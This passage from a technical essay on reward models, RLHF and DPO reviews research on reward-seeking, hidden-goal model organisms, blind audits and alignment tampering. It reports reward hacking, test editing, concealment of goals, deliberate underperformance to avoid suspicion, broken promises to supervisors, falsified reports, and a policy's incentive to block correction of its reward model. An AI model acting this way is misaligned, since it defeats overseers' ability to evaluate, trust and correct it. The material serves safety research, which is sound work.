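Alex Turner takes an opposing view in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that reward shapes a policy's habits and is not, by default, what the policy aims at. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm uses the score to adjust the network, but the policy never has to see the score, predict it or have any concept of it. For example, the chatbot whose unearned praise grew from 1% of its responses could have learned to give more of it without any concept of a reward model. On this view, developers can learn from the history of rewards which behaviours training has strengthened, but not whether the policy has a goal or what that goal is.

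Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, accept that a policy can earn high reward consistently without representing reward. They call a policy reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about the grader. How often training on many tasks produces such a policy is still disputed and has to be settled by experiments. Turner's argument doesn't rule out reward-seekers, but it means that high reward is not evidence of one.

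Some arguments that training will produce schemers rely on counting possible goals, which works only if training is roughly equally likely to produce each one. In these arguments, a policy that scores well is probably a schemer, because a vast number of long-term goals would each give a capable policy a reason to score well and few goals match the designers' intention. By the same reasoning, neural networks would never generalize, because functions that fit the training examples and fail everywhere else far outnumber those that work. Networks often do generalize, so training must be much more likely to produce some functions than others. Counting also can't show whether a schemer is more likely than a patchwork of habits, because the number of possible patchworks is vast too. An argument based on what training reinforces, such as Redwood Research's, avoids this objection but needs evidence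 about real training runs.

### A policy built to please reward models

Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, built a reward-seeker to study a model whose goal they knew. They started with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial chatbot, and a fictional Oxford study of 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. According to the study, reward models favour, for example, recipes with chocolate, Python code with unidiomatic variable names, and health advice that doesn't send the user to a doctor, even though users dislike these things. Another model wrote roughly 520,000 documents set in this fictional world, including news articles, company memos and chat logs.

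Training on the documents taught the policy about the errors. On multiple-choice questions about the fictional study, it gave the right answer an average probability of 90%, compared with 42% for the original model. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and held out the other five. In supervised fine-tuning, the policy imitated about 74,000 responses from a copy that was instructed to maximize its reward-model score. The researchers deleted those instructions from the training examples and excluded every example in which a held-out error could have applied.

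During the reinforcement learning that followed, a language model checked each response for the 47 trained errors and rewarded the policy for exploiting them. It also heavily penalized any mention of reward-model biases, to teach the policy to hide its goal. The training did not use a reward model trained on preferences, because a real one would have penalized the exploits.

The table shows how often the policy exploited an error when it had the opportunity. The original model's rates are above zero because some of these behaviours, such as putting chocolate in a cake, are common anyway.

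| Stage | 47 trained errors | 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The held-out errors included complimenting the user in Chinese and leaving climate change out of discussions of the environment. The policy had been trained on documents describing how reward models favour these behaviours, but it had never been rewarded for them. If it had learned only the grader's judgements, there would have been no reason to expect these behaviours to become more common. Without the documents, the same training produced much less of this behaviour, so a general drift towards odd responses doesn't explain the result. Results were similar when two other sets of five errors were held out.

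A harder test used errors that were not in the documents. The prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered reward-model bias, such as a preference for needless code blocks. The user then asked about a different article. In other prompts, the researchers attributed the same kind of preference to other judges, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. The score was how much more often the policy showed the preference when it was attributed to reward models than when it was attributed to other judges. This score was close to zero for the original model and after training on the documents, then rose during the later training.

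Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, put that rise at 11 percentage points. They repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with the same documents, but replaced supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with direct training on pairs of responses. In each pair, a language model had judged that one response exploited more errors than the other. The resulting policy also exploited held-out errors. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the policy exploited them less than it had after training on only the documents. The researchers suspect this happened because their filter left in examples where a held-out error could have applied but the response didn't exploit it.

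The Llama policy hardly responded to errors disclosed in the prompt. It displayed the preferences of reward models only slightly more often than those of other judges, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. It may have learned to act on the list in the documents without learning to please graders in general. A test on held-out errors from the same list can't distinguish these two goals, so evaluators also need to test the policy on errors from outside the list.

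In both experiments, the researchers instilled the goal deliberately. They supplied the list of errors, demonstrated how to exploit them and directly rewarded the policy for doing so. The results show that a policy can learn to seek high scores from a reward model and that tests can detect this, but they don't show how often ordinary RLHF produces such a policy.

### What auditors could find without being told

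Marks and colleagues also ran a blind audit, in which four teams received the finished policy without knowing its goal or how the researchers had trained it. Each team had to explain why the policy ended poems with an extra verse about the poem itself, and list related behaviours. A team succeeded if it traced this habit to known reward-model errors and identified more than 90% of those errors.

| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Hours elapsed | Total researcher-hours |
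|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network and training data | Internal features | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Network and training data | Internal features and prefilled answers | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Network and training data, but no feature tools | Prefilled answers and keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Did not find the goal | 14+ | 70+ |

The feature tools were sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. To prefill an answer, the auditor writes the opening words of the policy's reply and has the policy continue from there. Team 3 used an opening that read like the policy's reminder to itself of what not to mention, and some continuations mentioned reward models or an Oxford study.

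All three successful teams found the fictional documents, which made up about one in 10,000 text sequences in the pretraining data they received. Their presence made the audit easier than a real one, since ordinary training data may never state a policy's goal. Marks and colleagues later found that a text search using Team 1's own prompt and a small separate model ranked one of these documents 20th, so the fastest solution may not have required looking inside the network. The feature tools did better than text search when the auditor had only examples of the odd behaviour.

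Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours, although the policy would have listed all 52 errors if someone had asked it about the Oxford study. The team had no training data to check, so it couldn't rule out that developers had trained each behaviour separately.

Asking the policy about its goal is an even weaker test if training has rewarded concealment. When Marks and colleagues let the network write in a voice other than the assistant's, it revealed information about the errors in 1.2% of conversations in which it also played the user, and in 11.4% of texts that described the assistant from outside. In the Llama replication, both methods found almost nothing after training for secrecy. Sheshadri and colleagues did find an internal feature that was active both when the policy exploited an error and when it read the fictional documents. They didn't run a blind audit, so it is unclear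 whether an auditor would have recognised what the feature meant.

### Changing what the policy believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted to measure reward-seeking in policies that nobody had trained to show it. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a policy's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. Measuring it requires changing those beliefs and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

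It is easy to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models may recognise that they are being tested. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and wrote the code that the user preferred. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the policy's beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents, as in the auditing experiment. The documents described what graders and others prefer but never showed a model acting on those preferences, so the policy had no behaviour to copy.

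Changing beliefs about the grader alone gave misleading results. A policy that learns that graders like a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for the users' sake. One policy trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents about a fictional European law and concluded that the leadership must endorse the law. The researchers solved this by setting two authorities against each other. They trained one copy of the policy to believe that the grader prefers a feature and users prefer its opposite, and trained another copy to believe the reverse. Let $p_1$ be how often the feature appears in the work of the copy that believes the grader prefers it, and $p_2$ how often it appears in the work of the copy that believes users prefer it. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

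$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} \;-\; \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Log-odds keep differences visible when rates are close to 0 or 100%. A positive result means that the policy sides with the grader.

Most of the tests used three Python style choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The opposing authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional law. Each copy read about 9,200 documents, half about each of two authorities.

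To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, by imitation, each to please a different authority. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority in every case. For the version trained to please graders, swapping the preferences of the grader and users changed its use of one style by 81 percentage points. The results were less clear for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three other sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already did and the training was too weak to reverse this.

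### More reward-seeking later in training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. This run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results can't show what effect a reward model fitted to human preferences would have had. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of authorities, style and direction, and gave the copies 14 sets of coding tasks.

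Averaged over all the tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, whichever authority opposed it. When two other authorities conflicted, the result changed little across checkpoints, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints were simply more responsive to any document they read. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on short Python tasks and weaker or uncertain on two of the other main sets.

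A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The policy could finish a task only by using a forbidden file-editing tool, and to get access it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that demands honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards task completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
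|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise were about 68 times as high when the grader rewarded completion; for the early checkpoint, they were about twice as high. A second task, in which the policy could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as when it believed that the grader rewarded completion. Most of the gap therefore comes from the condition in which the policy became honest because it believed that the grader wanted honesty, although the leadership supposedly did not. The policy could behave just as well in any evaluation it recognised as a test of honesty, and the evaluator would learn little about how it behaves elsewhere.

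Training on a reward that a policy can cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research supplied versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, that had learned to edit the unit tests that determined their reward. On one style feature, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points for the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 15 and 2 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the hacking versions had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them. Kimi's smaller shift is harder to interpret because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may be less relevant to another company's model.

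### How far to trust the measure

The change between checkpoints is the strongest evidence, because any flaw in the documents affects every checkpoint. The absolute size of a gap is less reliable, because one authority's documents might be more believable than another's and the fine-tuning could have side effects. Each rate also comes from a single fine-tuned copy. In a check on a smaller model, five repetitions of one setting gave rates within six percentage points of each other, but their documents overlapped by more than 80%.

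A small gap may arise because the policy isn't a reward-seeker or because it failed to recall the documents during the task. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their training recipe and documents extensively before the method worked reliably. They caution that a researcher testing an unfamiliar model couldn't tell a real absence of reward-seeking from a poor set-up. Most of the tasks were also short, and the rise over training was observed in one run of one model. More capable models might notice the implanted beliefs and hide their response.

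The measure doesn't show why the policy follows the grader. A policy scheming to avoid retraining would produce the same gap as one that seeks approval for its own sake. The result applies only to the kinds of task tested, since a policy might reason about graders when it writes code and about users when it chats.

### Signs of reasoning about graders

Some policies reason about their graders unprompted. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. So at least 7% of transcripts contain such an action without stated reasoning about the grader, and reading the reasoning alone would miss some of these actions.

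Højmark and colleagues cite similar evidence from other developers' models. According to Anthropic, early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their output accordingly. Claude Mythos Preview gained access to the correct answers for a task and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests.

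These cases show that frontier models can represent their graders and act on what they infer, which we would not expect from Turner's argument alone. They don't show that grader approval is a general goal, because a policy can think about its grader and then do what the user wants, and because the reported examples were selected for being striking.

Measurements inside the network can reveal signs of grader awareness that are absent from the model's written reasoning. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found such signs even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This result is stronger evidence than the model's own words because it shows that the representation affected what the model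 did.

### When no grader is present

A reward-seeking policy's behaviour is hardest to predict when there is no reward to seek. Redwood Research describes two possibilities. The policy may always act as if it were in training, however strong the evidence against this. Training might favour that habit, since a policy that stops seeking reward whenever it wrongly thinks training is over will lose reward. Alternatively, the policy may care about reward only to the extent that it thinks it is in training. In deployment, its other motives, good or bad, would then determine its behaviour.

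One proposed way to test which goal a policy has learned is an *honest test*, in which developers truthfully offer the policy control of its own training process in an isolated environment and see what it does. A pure reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that developers will then refuse to deploy it, because it cares only about the current reward. But the policy may not believe the offer. An influence-seeker or a schemer would decline it to protect its chance of deployment, so a policy that declines could have the intended goal or one of the most dangerous alternatives.

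### An order for the tests

An evaluator can start with the test that takes the least effort and use each result to choose the next test. The first test uses prompts on which the training grader makes a known mistake. Independent judges should score the responses, and the evaluator should also check that the policy is able to exploit the mistake. Otherwise, the policy may score well only because it has not found the exploit yet, as with policy B in the three-policy example.

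| Test | Result | What the result would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a known grader error | Does the intended task | Trusting the policy where this error could arise, but not yet elsewhere |
| | Exploits the error | Repairing the grader, and testing for reward-seeking before relying on the repair |
| A new bias, attributed to the grader or to someone else | Adopts it more often for the grader | Treating good results on other evaluations as possible attempts to please a grader |
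| | Shows no difference, although it recalls the bias | Looking for absorbed errors or habits, and retraining on prompts that expose them |
| Opposite beliefs about grader and developer | Follows the grader | Relying on the policy only where grading is accurate and continues |
| | Follows the developer | More trust on similar tasks, if the method works on a comparable known reward-seeker |
| Tasks with no sign of grading | Behaves worse | Limiting the policy to work that someone checks |
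| | Behaves as well | Little more trust unless the policy really believes that no one will check |

The disclosed-bias test needs many responses. With 300 responses in each condition and rates near 20%, a difference of less than about 6 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The policy might also recognise the prompt as a test, so the evaluator should disclose the bias through fine-tuning as well as in the prompt.

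One test result is seldom enough to establish which goal a policy has learned. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% probability that a policy is a reward-seeker, and that a reward-seeker would fail the disclosed-bias test 60% of the time and any other policy 10% of the time. A failure raises the probability to 60%, while a pass lowers it only to 10%. A 10% probability might be low enough to release a writing assistant whose users read everything it produces, but it would be too high to let the policy do unsupervised security work.

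Correcting the reward model and training again addresses the cause if the policy has absorbed the reward model's errors. The same correction may also improve a reward-seeker's behaviour at once, but only where the policy expects the corrected grader to apply, so developers need to know whether the improvement extends to tasks without that grader.

Developers also have to avoid training the policy to pass the tests. Redwood Research warns that if developers keep removing visible reward-seeking, they may end up with a policy that hides it, or with an influence-seeker or schemer that is harder to detect. Keeping the tests out of the training data helps but isn't enough, because developers who keep whichever version passes are still selecting for passing. After a change in training improves the results, they need new tests and an explanation of why the change worked.

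## Removing the reward model or updating it during training

Correcting a reward model and then retraining the policy on it works only if the two are separate networks. Designers can drop the reward model by training the policy directly on comparisons, or by using a program to check the policy's outputs and assign the reward. They can also keep the reward model and refit it throughout training, using new judgements of the policy's current behaviour.

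### How DPO turns a policy into its own reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces the two learning steps with one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the usual objective of reward minus a KL penalty. As in the earlier examples, the policy that maximizes this objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

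Here $Z(x)$ is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response, so computing it for a language model is impractical. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores on the same prompt, so this term cancels. Developers can therefore use the first term as the score and adjust the policy itself until it makes the judges' choices probable. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

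$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the *implicit reward*, which measures how far training has raised or lowered a response's probability. It starts at zero for every response. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has made the chosen response three times as probable and the rejected one half as probable. Their implicit rewards are 0.11 and −0.07, and the predicted probability of the judge's choice is about 54%. A prediction of 73% requires a difference of one point between the implicit rewards, so training would have to multiply the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A fully optimized RLHF policy would change these odds by the same factor if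 the reward model scored the two responses one point apart.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, implicit rewards can express any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model can. In their tests on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO. It was also simpler to run, because the policy does not have to generate responses during training.

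### What merging the two steps leaves unsolved

In DPO, every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward once the KL penalty is included, even a policy that has learned nonsense. The policy gap measured against that reward is therefore always zero and uninformative. The policy still has to generalize from a limited set of comparisons to every response it might give, and there is no separate reward model to check it against.

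The loss also leaves much of the policy's behaviour undetermined. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses each start with a probability of 10%, and training lowers them to 5% and 1%. The loss falls because the chosen response is now five times as probable as the rejected one. But 14 percentage points of probability have moved to other responses, and this comparison does not constrain which ones.

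Developers also lose a way to diagnose failures. With a separate reward model, they can score a jailbroken answer and a refusal to see which network went wrong. An implicit reward shows only which of the two answers training made more probable relative to the starting model. Leike and colleagues value keeping the reward model separate because people can test it against users' judgements before deciding how far to trust the policy. They also expect the reward model to be easier to interpret and debug than the policy, if judging an outcome is easier than producing it.

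Developers still need to find out when further training stops helping. In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reported overoptimization with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how well implicit rewards generalize. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same six language models (1 to 8 billion parameters), using the same comparisons and loss. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, while an implicit one adds up changes in the log-probabilities of individual tokens.

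The explicit models usually ranked new responses from the same dataset, and responses that the researchers had paraphrased or translated, more accurately than the implicit models did. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both kinds of model, the implicit models did about as well or better.

Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how training on one comparison changes the rewards of other responses. Raising an explicit model's score for a response also tends to raise its scores for responses with similar internal representations, which may include paraphrases. Raising the implicit reward of a response makes the particular tokens in that response more probable. A paraphrase uses different tokens, so its reward may stay the same or fall.

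They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit reward models do worse because they have to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. The task was to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point once and are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models judged 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit ones, but could not produce a single correct cycle. Evidently, a model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them.

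These results matter for harmful answers in unusual styles, which make reward-model errors hard to rule out. A DPO policy might learn to avoid a harmful answer in plain English but avoid the same answer less reliably in another language. However, Razin and colleagues measured rankings, not the behaviour of finished policies. An RLHF policy also has to generalize from its reward model's scores, and this second step could shrink the advantage of having an explicit reward model.

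### When the statistics favour each method

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* compares the two methods in a simplified setting where the reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features and the policy has a similar form with $d_P$ features. Both methods pay a cost for the KL penalty. Leaving out that cost, constants and logarithmic factors, the regret from learning on $n$ comparisons is about

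$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

DPO's term starts higher but falls faster as data accumulate. If the policy and the reward each need 1,000 features and $\beta$ is 0.1, the two methods' terms are equal at 100,000 comparisons. If the policy needs 10,000 features and the reward still needs 1,000, they are equal only at 10 million. So RLHF has the advantage when comparisons are scarce, or when the reward is much simpler than the behaviour needed to earn it. According to the paper, the second condition probably holds in many tasks with a sequence of steps, and large language models usually have fewer comparisons than dimensions, which also favours RLHF.

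DPO has the advantage when comparisons are plentiful relative to the number of features. It can also do better when no setting of the reward model matches the true reward. If the best setting is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ on any response, the bound for RLHF contains an extra $2\epsilon$ that more data cannot remove. The bound for DPO also has an extra term, but lowering $\beta$ as the data grow can shrink it. This comparison assumes that the policy model can represent the best policy under the KL penalty.

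Real networks are not weighted sums of fixed features, and the constants missing from the formulas could greatly change the crossover points. A developer can therefore use the formulas to judge which conditions favour each method, but not to decide how many comparisons to collect. Poor coverage of the relevant responses weakens both bounds.

### What checkable rewards remove and what they leave

If a program can check the result, developers do not need to learn a reward from judgements. This removes the errors that come from too few comparisons or from copying judges' tastes. A program that compares a final number with the known answer gives the same score regardless of the explanation's length, hedging or language. Developers can also fix bugs in the program directly instead of collecting more judgements and hoping that a network generalizes from them.

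Even without a reward model, the policy can pass the check without doing what the designers wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that such checks usually score only the outcome, not how the policy reached it. A valid proof and a fabricated argument get the same reward if they end in the same answer. The policy may therefore learn to guess, invent its reasoning or misuse tools. If it can edit files, it may also rewrite the tests.

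Suppose a policy solves 40% of its multiple-choice problems properly and guesses among four options on the rest. It earns a reward on 55% of problems, and 27% of those rewards go to guesses. Training reinforces whatever reasoning came with the lucky guesses. The program has graded the final answers correctly, but the intended reward for an unsound solution may be low.

Checkable rewards don't prevent the policy from generalizing wrongly either. CoinRun awarded points exactly as its designers intended, and the policy still learned to run to the right. The main benefit of checkable rewards for someone investigating such a failure is that they are easier to inspect, which makes it easier to tell whether the policy caused it.

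### Refitting the reward model to the policy's current behaviour

For tasks without a reliable check, developers can keep the reward model and update it during training. They sample responses from the current policy, ask judges to compare them, add the comparisons to the dataset and refit the reward model. They then train the policy on the new scores, either from where it stopped or from the starting model, and repeat the cycle. If the policy has begun to exploit an error in the reward model, responses that do so should appear in the new sample, where judges can rank them lower.

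The bound by Tang and colleagues shows how much this could help. When the starting model supplied all the data, the coverage coefficient in that bound was at least 148 at a KL divergence of 10. If a fraction $w$ of the data comes from the current policy, the coefficient for that policy is at most $1/\sqrt{w}$, which is 2.24 when $w$ is a fifth. The coefficient starts to rise again as soon as the policy changes, so developers have to keep labelling new outputs. The calculation also assumes that the judges are right.

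Two results described earlier support the method indirectly. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking in Atari games only when the reward model was frozen. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found that training a reward model on the starting policy's own responses made it more accurate on those responses. Neither result shows how often a developer of a large language model should relabel, or how much error would remain.

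The new comparisons should supplement the old ones instead of replacing them. Otherwise the reward model may lose what it learned from earlier behaviour, as the walking robot's reward model lost what it had learned about lying still.

### Repairing a policy with an intact reward model

An accurate reward model can also help after deployment. Leike and colleagues claim that when changed conditions make a policy useless, developers can sometimes fix it with further training, provided the reward model still works. They cite *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018), which trained policies to follow instructions in simple grid worlds. Its reward model learned to recognise whether a state satisfied an instruction, while the policy learned how to reach such a state. The paper therefore proposed reusing the reward model to train or fine-tune other policies.

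This could work in a grid world because the reward model took only states as input, not the actions that led to them. If the controls changed, the policy would fail, but a finished arrangement of blocks would look the same, so the reward model could still provide rewards for retraining the policy. Both networks might fail if the appearance of the blocks changed.

The claim therefore applies to changes that affect how to do a task but not how to recognise success. A new kind of prompt often affects both a chatbot's ability to answer well and the reward model's ability to recognise a good answer, since the reward model may not have been trained on good answers to such prompts. Developers should check the reward model against fresh judgements from the new situation before using it to repair the policy.

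With DPO, no independent reward model is available for this. Developers could freeze a copy of the trained policy and use its implicit reward to score another policy, but the copy would share any mistakes the original made in the new situation. Developers would usually need new comparisons instead.

### Errors that do their damage before anyone can label them

Relabelling limits how often a policy can repeat an exploit, but it can't prevent the first instance. This is a major problem if the policy controls something in the real world and its first serious exploit can't be undone, though it matters little if a chatbot produces a bad answer during training and nobody acts on it.

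The danger is greatest for a policy that can plan, meaning that it can find a high-scoring course of action without having tried it. Suppose the judges are always right but too slow to score everything, and developers refit the reward model throughout training. Suppose also that the policy's only goal is a high score from the reward model. If the reward model is wrong about an outcome unlike any in its data, the policy could find that outcome by reasoning about the world. It would then carry out its plan before any judge had seen an example of that outcome.

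A policy that could read the reward model's weights might search very effectively by computing which inputs score highest, much as researchers compute the image that a classifier rates most dog-like. Such images often look nothing like a dog. There are so many possible outcomes that the highest-scoring one may well be strange, even if the reward model is accurate on everything familiar.

Such a policy might also anticipate the correction. Leike and colleagues consider it an advantage that a policy has no incentive to change its reward model if it rates future outcomes by the current one. But it may have an incentive to stop developers from changing the reward model, because after a correction it would pursue different outcomes, which the current model may score lower.

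One reply is that reward models may become accurate enough for their highest-scoring outcomes to be good, but this would require accuracy over all the outcomes a planner could reach, not just those near the training data. Another is to penalize outcomes that look unfamiliar, since recognizing that an outcome is new should be easier than judging whether it is good. The policy might then avoid beneficial changes too, or find a harmful outcome that the detector wrongly classifies as familiar. KL penalties and cautious ensembles work similarly and have the limits already described.

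Leike and colleagues acknowledge that feedback on past behaviour is only reactive, and they suggest ways to get judgements earlier. Users could judge hypothetical outcomes, perhaps from written descriptions, and a planning policy could query them about an outcome before bringing it about. Separate constraints could block dangerous actions, which is safer than giving those actions a large negative reward that a later reward might outweigh. A policy could also write a plan for people to approve before another component carries it out. These proposals address the timing problem, but they depend on people or constraints detecting a dangerous plan from its description.

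The argument also assumes that the policy aims at the reward model's score, and training may not produce such a policy. A policy that has only learned habits would find most exploits by trial and error, usually in small steps, and regular relabelling would have a good chance of catching them. Evidence about which goal a policy has learned therefore also helps show how safe it is to rely on relabelling.

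### A policy that fills its own preference data

A different problem arises because the policy supplies the responses that judges compare. If its better responses share some irrelevant feature, judges will prefer responses with that feature even if they dislike the feature, and the reward model may learn to reward it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a policy to test this in *Alignment Tampering*.

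In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to respond in two ways to prompts containing the words "can you". About half of the responses were meant to be helpful and safe but mention "AI" repeatedly, and the rest were meant to be poor or harmful and not mention it. In a test, 42% of the model's responses to such prompts contained "AI", compared with 12% of its responses to other prompts.

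The researchers sampled four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and paired the best with the worst. Only the preferred response mentioned "AI" in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12%. With twenty human judges, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%. However, when GPT-4.1 compared responses that differed mainly in whether they mentioned "AI", it chose the version without the word 79.4% of the time.

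A reward model trained on these comparisons preferred the "AI" version in 76.9% of matched pairs. Training the policy on it with PPO raised the share of responses containing the word from 19% to 100%. PPO used a very weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$), but DPO also reached 100% with $\beta = 0.1$. Choosing the best of 16 responses raised the share from 20% to 60%. Best-of-N sampling also amplified nine other biases, including promotion of Tesla, sexist propaganda and statements favouring the model's own survival.

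Hahm and colleagues then replaced their reward model with four that other developers had trained on other data. The table compares how these models rated the word itself with how they scored the policy's responses. The scales differ, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Reward model | Prefers the "AI" version in matched pairs | Mean score of policy's responses with "AI" | Mean score of those without |
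|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's data | 76.9% | 6.57 | −1.91 |
| Skywork | 24.2% | −6.34 | −37.4 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| URM | 12.9% | 6.43 | −0.11 |
| QRM | 30.3% | 2.44 | 1.42 |

All four outside models gave lower scores to responses containing the word when the responses were otherwise similar. The policy's responses with the word still scored higher, because they were better in other ways and the policy rarely produced a good response without it. Selecting by these scores therefore amplified the bias too, even though the outside models had made no obvious error.

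This part of the experiment used only best-of-N sampling, which can't create a kind of response that the policy never gives. In reinforcement learning, an outside reward model would favour a good response without the word if the policy happened to produce one. It is unknown whether the policy would do so often enough to remove the bias.

To isolate the effect of the preference data, the researchers used the biased comparisons to train reward models for two ordinary policies whose good responses had no special link to the word "AI". After PPO, use of the word rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one policy and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. The bias can thus pass through the reward model to a different policy, but the effect was much smaller than when the policy's own good responses were linked to the word. In another test, which used best-of-N sampling, a dataset with only 5% biased comparisons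 amplified the bias about as much as the original dataset did, while smaller proportions did not.

### Five rounds of relabelling

Hahm and colleagues also tested whether relabelling would correct the problem. In each round, they used the best policy so far to generate responses to 2,560 new prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank the responses, added the comparisons to the dataset and refitted the reward model. They then trained the starting policy again on the refitted model's scores.

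In the second and third rounds, the bias grew as fast as in the first. It grew more slowly in the fourth and was much weaker in the fifth, but by then the quality of responses was also improving more slowly. Over the five rounds, the share of pairs in which only the preferred response mentioned "AI" fell from 41% to 17%, while the share in which both responses mentioned it rose from 3% to 65%.

These percentages suggest that relabelling diluted the bias more than it corrected it. If each prompt supplied one pair, the dataset grew from 5,120 to 15,360 pairs. The number of pairs in which only the preferred response mentioned "AI" rose from about 2,100 to about 2,600, while the number in which only the rejected response mentioned it stayed at about six. Nearly all the policy's new responses contained the word, so the judges almost never had a chance to prefer a good response without it.

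This supports Wang and colleagues' concern that a grader and a policy that adapt to each other may stabilize shared blind spots instead of removing them. A developer who suspected this bias could add matched pairs that differ only in their use of the word. GPT-4.1 would mostly have judged those pairs correctly. For an unknown bias, comparing the policy's responses with those of unrelated models might supply the missing contrast, but the experiment did not test this.

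Three reward-model designs meant to resist such errors did not solve the problem under PPO. With the first, which averages the weights of several reward models, the policy beat the starting policy in more than 90% of comparisons, but the bias reached 100%. With the other two, the bias was limited to 59% and 67%, but the policies beat the starting policy in only 64% and 70% of comparisons.

One detection method looks for two distinct clusters of responses with different rewards. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased policy and 2 for an ordinary one. The most common pair of words in the flagged prompts was "can you", which gave a clue to the trigger, although the pair appeared in only 44% of them.

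The researchers deliberately created the link between the word and quality, and they say it is an open question whether such links arise in ordinary training. The effect does not require any intent on the policy's part, because a habit that happens to accompany good answers is enough to produce it. OpenAI's reuse of model outputs in the goblin case shows one way such a habit can enter training data.

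### Choosing between the designs

A checkable reward suits tasks where the final result contains nearly everything people care about, such as a calculation with a known answer. It suits software less well if the tests cover only a small part of what users need. Developers who use a checkable reward should use some of the human effort this saves to check how the policy earned its rewards, especially if the policy can access the test files.

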